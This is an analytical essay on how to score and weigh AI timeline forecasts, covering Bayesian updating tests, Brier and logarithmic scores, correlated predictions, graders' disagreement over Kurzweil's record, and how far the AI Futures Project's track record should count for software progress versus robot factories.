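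A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a warning sign. Lifland moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16, so he may have been adjusting too slowly. One of his reasons for the mid-2024 change was that he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their views are good evidence only if they knew something he didn't.

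This test works properly only for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date. A median date can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone always thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within the next five years. Each year without AGI then moves their median a year later, although nothing else has changed.

Medians also exaggerate some changes of mind. In August 2026 Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 10% and 50% dates are two and a half years apart, while his 50% and 90% dates are almost 41 years apart. If he lowered his probability for January 2030 by ten percentage points, his median would probably move later by much more than it would move earlier if he raised that probability by ten.

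The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test for whether someone changes their mind too much. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 at 50%, its highest value, and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster,

expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p(1 − p)

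Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and new evidence is equally likely to move her to 70% or 30%. Either way, the squared change is 0.2², or 0.04. Her uncertainty, measured as the probability times one minus the probability, also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

Another forecaster goes from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, 30% and finally 70%. Her squared changes add up to 0.50, but her uncertainty has also fallen by only 0.04. She has learned very little for someone who changed her mind so much. A forecaster can also move too little, by becoming almost certain without ever changing her estimate much at once.

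The equation holds only on average, so one series of revisions proves little. Suppose a rational forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and then learns whether it happened. The squared change in her forecast is 0.01 if it didn't, which has a 90% chance, and 0.81 if it did. The average is 0.09, which equals her initial uncertainty. But anyone who saw only a case where the event happened would find nine times as much movement as expected and might wrongly conclude that she had overreacted.

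The AI Futures Project has published too few probabilities for fixed dates to allow a proper test. Suppose one of its forecasters had given TED-AI before 2028 a 40% chance in April 2025, 15% in January 2026, 25% in August and 50% in November (only the last is close to a published figure). The squared changes add up to 0.135, while uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. That looks like too much movement, but the series is short, and a sensible forecaster who got surprising news twice could easily produce it. Finding out whether AI forecasters overreact would require many of them to record probabilities for the same events over several years.

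### The acceleration that had a 4% chance

The team itself reported that in August its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. Without that figure, outsiders couldn't judge the size of the mistake.

A forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions at 4% should expect about one of them to come true. But this one was central to the project's dates, and the other authors gave it an even lower chance in their versions. The forecast also covered less than three months. AI couldn't have changed enough in that time to explain the whole gap, so the team had probably misjudged how much AI was already helping in August.

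The miss should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose a reader had been 80% sure in August that the model was sound, and thought an acceleration of 1.7x had a 4% chance if it was and a 30% chance if it wasn't. After learning that the acceleration had happened, the reader should be only about 35% sure:

(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.35

The team got the earliest date in the November update, February 2027, by discarding every run of the model that didn't match METR's estimate, which left only a small fraction. That is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its settings were uncertain, but if the model is wrong, the remaining runs may have reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons. When the team also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.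 The simpler extrapolations, which range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, depend less on the model and are probably a better guide.

The 1.7x figure is also an estimate. If the true speed-up from AI was closer to 1.2x, which fits the low end of METR's range, the team may have been wrong to change its August forecast in November. But if METR is right, the team had been too cautious, the opposite of what Marcus accused it of.

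### How to score a forecast that assumes no slowdown

The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August the project used a stricter condition, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team hadn't thought much about the question, and some members were already ignoring possible slowdowns. So a small part of the difference between the older and newer dates could come from a change in what the team was forecasting.

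A conditional forecast is usually scored like a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that an SAR will arrive by the end of 2027 if companies carry on. If they do carry on and no SAR arrives by then, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36. If governments stop the largest training runs in March, the forecast isn't scored.

But companies had already paused some work in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November.

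Even a two-week pause would cancel the forecast under the August condition, but probably not under the November one, because METR found that Anthropic's progress was unusually fast during those months. The word "substantial" still leaves room for excuses, so the forecasters should define it now. One possible rule is to extend the deadline by the length of any pause at the leading company, and to cancel the forecast if pauses total more than three months. With six weeks of pauses, a forecast for the end of 2027 would run until mid-February 2028.

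Cancelling forecasts creates another problem, because people are most likely to stop AI development when it is moving alarmingly fast. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with an 80% chance of a SAR in 2027, or a slow one, with a 20% chance. Without intervention, the overall chance would be 50%. If governments intervene in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the slow ones, a SAR would arrive in only 41% of the remaining cases. A forecaster who correctly said 50% for a world without intervention would seem to have overestimated AI's speed, because the scoring leaves out many of the fast cases.

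Conditional forecasts also don't give the overall chance of the event. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 60% without a substantial slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall chance is 47.5%. Someone could therefore agree that a SAR is likely if nobody slows down and still put the overall chance below half. Zvi doesn't say whether his figure for 2027 allows for a slowdown, so he may disagree with the project less than he appears to.

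A slowdown was a serious possibility by December 2026. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes a second essay by Amodei on slowing the pace of leading AI companies, which lists five things Amodei wants in any new law. But whether governments or companies will act is a political question. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that AI forecasters' methods for predicting technical progress often fail when applied to politics, where the forecasters already have a worse record. The AI Futures Project avoids that problem by assuming no slowdown, but anyone planning for 2027 still needs an estimate of how likely one is.

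## How much should a track record count?

Kokotajlo has mostly been right about AI software, while superforecasters have mostly underestimated it. His 2027 forecasts deserve some weight for this, but less than a count of his correct predictions suggests, and he has almost no record on factories.

### What a score measures

The Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, is easiest to understand from an example. A forecaster makes 20 predictions. She gives ten of them an 80% chance, and eight of those come true. She gives the other ten a 30% chance, and three come true. Her average score is

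(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.185

Her calibration is perfect, because the events happened exactly as often as she said they would. But someone who gave all 20 events a 55% chance would also have perfect calibration, since 11 of the 20 happened. He would score 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 he could get by always answering 50%, because his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from the ones that didn't.

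The Brier score works less well for rare events. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching olympiad gold in 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84, although the experts had thought it almost four times as likely. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened, puts them further apart, at 3.8 and 2.5. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes, where it matters a great deal whether a forecaster said 1% or 10% (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023).

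Neither score can be calculated for a story that gives no probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that having half of your claims come true is a poor result if you were 90% sure of each, but a good one if you were 50% sure. A grader can't fix this by adding probabilities later, because the score depends on which ones the grader picks. Of the 35 predictions from Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, 19 were right and seven were wrong. If he was 70% sure of each of those 26, his Brier score is 0.20. If he was 95% sure, it is 0.24, which is hardly better than guessing.

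### When ten correct predictions count as two

Two forecasters give probabilities to the same ten events, and all ten happen. One had given each event 80%, the other 40%. If the events are independent, the first forecaster had given the whole run of ten a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, and the second had given it 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Dividing one by the other gives

(0.8 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

so the evidence favours the first forecaster by 1,024 to 1. Anyone who had trusted them equally should now be 99.9% sure that the first has the better probabilities.

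But five of the events may have been benchmark results that all depended on language models continuing to improve, and the other five may have been sales figures that all depended on businesses continuing to buy. In that case only two independent things happened, so the ratio is 2², or 4 to 1, and the reader should be 80% sure instead of 99.9%. Both forecasters' results look the same in either case, because all ten events happened.

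Most AI predictions of the past few years share causes in this way. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave two to four times as much probability to the actual results as the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same improvement in language models, so a fair figure in the experts' favour is much closer to the typical ratio, about 3 to 1, than to the 65 to 1 produced by multiplying the four ratios.

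Kokotajlo's 19 correct predictions should count as fewer than 19 independent successes. He predicted better chatbots, more spending on training, more revenue and growing hype, and all of these became likely once bigger language models turned out to be much more useful. His failures should also count as fewer, since several of his political misses came from one mistaken idea about AI propaganda.

Shared causes also make calibration hard to measure. If ten events will either all happen or all fail to happen, and a forecaster correctly gives each an 80% chance, there is an 80% chance that she sees all ten happen and a 20% chance that she sees none, but no chance that she sees exactly eight.

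Sceptics have a different problem, because each correct prediction is only weak evidence of good judgement. In one tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The superforecasters would need about eight independent successes of that size to reach 2 to 1. Many years without AGI are therefore weaker support for a sceptic's judgement than they may seem.

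### Does skill last over longer periods?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made superforecasters famous through his Good Judgment Project, a tournament for forecasting world events. Most of its questions had answers within six months, so it provides little evidence about superforecasters' skill at forecasting ten years ahead.

Muehlhauser looked for that evidence on behalf of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He searched for studies that had checked large numbers of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and paid researchers for a new one, but learned little from any of them. Some old forecasts are easy to check. In 1972 someone predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. Others are hard to judge, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody can say whether a program that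 beats people at chess but can do nothing else would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and almost no one had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted.

Tetlock and colleagues have since published a better test. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. These are the average Brier scores over the three periods:

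| Subject | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly did better at forecasting nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead, but had no advantage on borders. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast over time for borders as for nuclear weapons. So people can have skill at long-range forecasting, but expertise in a subject doesn't always make them better at predicting it.

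The study was small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

One likely reason for the difference is that people understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why borders move. Progress in AI software is somewhat more like building a bomb, because forecasters can track computing power and research spending. Whether governments would let AI systems run special economic zones is more like a border dispute. This is a reason to trust a good forecaster's dates for software progress further into the future than the political predictions in the same scenario.

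But a good record from calm years may be worth little when something unprecedented happens. The nuclear specialists had also given a lower chance of nuclear war than the generalists, and they scored better because no war came. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how both groups would have scored if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have done worse, scoring 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73 (lower is better). An intelligence explosion would be a similar break from the past, and forecasters who have done well by expecting steady progress would miss it.

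Participants in the 2022 tournament scored far better than a sample of the educated public, so they weren't simply guessing. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate they had been on the 38 answered questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. A reader who trusted only the most accurate quarter would still not know whose view of AI risk to adopt. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, so a correlation could still appear when the next questions have answers in 2030.

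### Was Ray Kurzweil right 7% of the time or 94%?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, has made detailed predictions about computing since 1990. He expects technology to improve exponentially, with each improvement speeding up the next, which makes his forecasts the closest older parallel to *AI 2027*. They are also the best-studied example of how much a forecaster's score depends on who does the grading.

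Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI predictions, divided Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil* he describes how nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, as did a separate group on a volunteering website. The programmer Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of 86% accuracy. Armstrong later repeated his exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

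| Grader | Predictions | Share true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 in one of his own counts | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 in another | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Website volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | Forecasts for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Differences between the lists can't explain the whole range, because the two groups of volunteers disagreed by 12 percentage points about identical statements. Vague wording leaves a lot of room for such disagreement. Kurzweil could call something "common" as soon as anyone could buy it, while a volunteer might expect to see it everywhere.

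Even a fair hit rate wouldn't show how skilled Kurzweil was. Volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a 50% success rate even though the bold prediction failed.

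Self-grading isn't always this generous. In January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoid robots will soon be dexterous, published predictions with dates running to 2050. He reviews them every New Year's Day (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). Readers can check his marks because he chose the dates in advance. The AI Futures Project's published spreadsheet serves the same purpose.

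### Choosing whose predictions to remember

If 1,000 people each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and people could mistake any of them for a skilled forecaster. The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is hard to distinguish from this kind of luck, because most people heard of it only after it had turned out well, and nobody has collected the other AI scenarios that people wrote that year. Millions of people read *AI 2027* before anyone knew how it would turn out, so its lower grade, between 65% and 75% of the predicted pace, is a fairer measure of its authors' skill.

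Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tried to avoid the same problem when he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score three mid-twentieth-century writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had predicted things rather like AI and weren't famous for having been right. Arb graded claims from their non-fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". That is mildly encouraging, and some of their successes were impressive. In 1964, for example, Asimov expected people to read documents and books on their phone screens. But no ordinary engineer of the time answered the same questions, so we can't tell how much better the three writers were than their contemporaries.

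Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and clear enough to check. The best of them, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions about the software industry right, and the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his bets. Luu admits that choosing successes from memory could bias the comparison. Caplan's perfect score also came mostly from betting against people's rash claims. Someone who bets this way is very useful for spotting nonsense but will almost never be the first to predict a big change.

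Luu's explanation of the difference is more useful than the percentages. The accurate forecasters knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within ten years. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil had rounded up a number and then assumed its growth would accelerate.

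*AI 2027* partly fits both descriptions. Its authors know AI research well and publish their errors, but its dates also depend heavily on growth that speeds itself up. Their expertise doesn't extend to manufacturing robot parts such as gearboxes.

### Who gains from a forecast?

Company heads can raise money by promising powerful AI soon. Organizations that warn about AI attract donors and readers when the danger seems close. Sceptics also have books and newsletters to sell, and some run companies whose products compete with the ones they criticize. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil co-founded a school that charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course, a business that depended on people believing his vision.

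Knowing who pays a forecaster, or that they have another motive to exaggerate, is a good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't prove that they are exaggerating. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists in nuclear proliferation to raise more false alarms than other people, because the specialists would have seemed more important if many countries were about to build bombs. But when specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

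The larger problem is that few people gain from being accurate. Muehlhauser found that nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies seemed to have checked them afterward. An example on the blog Overcoming Bias describes an 80-year-old who has made good 20-year forecasts three times in a row. The blogger expects that the public would mostly ignore such a person unless they also had high status. If so, a forecaster who wants attention does better to make a striking new prediction than to review old ones carefully.

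### Why an unlikely story can still have the right date

If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, some of them deliberately improbable, so its chance is much lower.

That doesn't refute its date, because most of the steps aren't necessary for it. OpenBrain could build a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if Chinese spies never stole a model and no whistleblower spoke to the press. If only four of the ten steps are necessary, the chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A second, independent way to reach the same result, with the same chance of success, would raise the total to 65%.

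People who multiply probabilities to criticize a forecast often forget that each number should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone might think there is a 30% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by December 2027. But if companies already had an automated coder by March 2027, progress would clearly be fast, and the same person might then say 70%. Multiplying by 30% instead of 70% would count the doubt about fast progress twice.

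People also tend to underestimate how yearly chances add up. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war amounts to 63% over a century if the years are independent. Similarly, a 10% yearly chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives amounts to 41% over five years.

The objection that probabilities multiply is much stronger against the robot factory forecast. Making a million robots a month by the end of 2028 requires several things to go right in sequence. Even after superintelligence arrives, governments have to waive their rules, owners have to convert the car plants in time, and suppliers have to make many times more precision gearboxes. If each of those three steps has an 80% chance, the forecast has about a 51% chance, before counting any doubt about superintelligence.

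### Seventy years of failed predictions

Experts have been wrong about AI since the field began, and every date predicted for human-level AI that has already passed was too early. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including one from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organizers had hoped that ten researchers could make a significant advance in a single summer. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

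This history is a good reason not to believe something just because leading researchers are confident about it. It is much weaker evidence against any particular year, because all the earlier predictions will have failed whether AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 or in 2127.

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and it gives a forecaster a starting point. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 70 years without human-level AI, the rule gives a 1 in 72 chance, or 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year. A forecaster could instead start from the 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would do everything better than people by 2027.

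We then have to adjust that starting point for the evidence since, including METR's findings at Anthropic and the apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if superhuman AI were a year away than if it were decades away. The table shows the resulting estimate for two possible values of that likelihood ratio.

| Starting chance | Evidence 5 times as likely | Evidence 30 times as likely |
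|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 7% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% | 77% |

Someone who starts from 1.4% can count everything since 1956 as evidence, including ChatGPT. Someone who starts from the survey can count only what has happened since 2023, because the researchers surveyed already knew about the rest. Few people would say that those three years alone justify a factor of 30. An AI that was superb at checkable problems but poor at choosing research questions could also have produced the proof. In METR's November tests, models designed useless evaluations, which is what one would expect if superhuman AI were further away. A factor of about five seems more reasonable, though nobody can measure it. With that factor, base rates and recent evidence together make 2027 a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

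There is much less evidence specific to robot factories, so base rates should count for more there. No industry in the historical comparisons grew as fast as the race ending requires, and no factory has yet been run by a superintelligent AI.

### Weighing software and factories separately

A reader can turn a forecaster's record into a weight as follows:

1. Write the claim as an event with a date, and estimate its probability without using the forecaster's figure.
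2. List the forecaster's earlier predictions on the same subject, and group those that share a cause.
3. For each group, divide the probability the forecaster gave to what happened by the probability an informed person would have given at the time. Multiply the results.
4. Use that ratio to raise or lower the forecaster's starting weight, then average the two estimates accordingly.

The third step needs guesswork when the forecaster gave no probabilities. For Kokotajlo's record on software, a ratio of about 3 to 1 seems fair, since his successes are real but share a few causes. For factories, his only relevant prediction, about chip plants, was wrong. A ratio of 1 to 2 would reflect that without making too much of one mistake.

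Other records also suggest treating the two subjects separately. The forecasters of 2022 underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen plants and carbon capture. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* who had graded the predictions thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Neither comparison involves robots, but both point to a weakness in forecasting physical technology.

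This example assumes a reader who would initially give any forecaster a weight of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 against the reader's own estimate. The probabilities are invented.

| | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | If so, a million robots a month by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own estimate | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster's estimate | 30% | 50% |
| Ratio from the record | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
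| Forecaster's new weight | 43% | 11% |
| Combined estimate | 19% | 14% |

The chance that both happen is 19% of 14%, or about 2.7%. If the reader had given the forecaster the same weight on factories as on software, the factory estimate would have been 27% instead of 14%, and the chance of both about 5%. Trusting a good software forecaster equally on factories would almost double the probability of the whole forecast, without any new evidence about factories.

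The track record for forecasts about robot factories will stay limited for a while, because the scenario's main claim about them depends on superintelligence arriving first. Armstrong and Sotala treat such conditional claims as a separate type of prediction. One of their examples, from 1994, is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy.

Forecasters could still start building a record by publishing probabilities for how many humanoids companies will ship in 2027, how many precision gearboxes suppliers will make, and whether Tesla will reach 20,000 robots a week by the end of that year. We would know the results shortly before February 2028, when OpenBrain starts buying car factories in the scenario.
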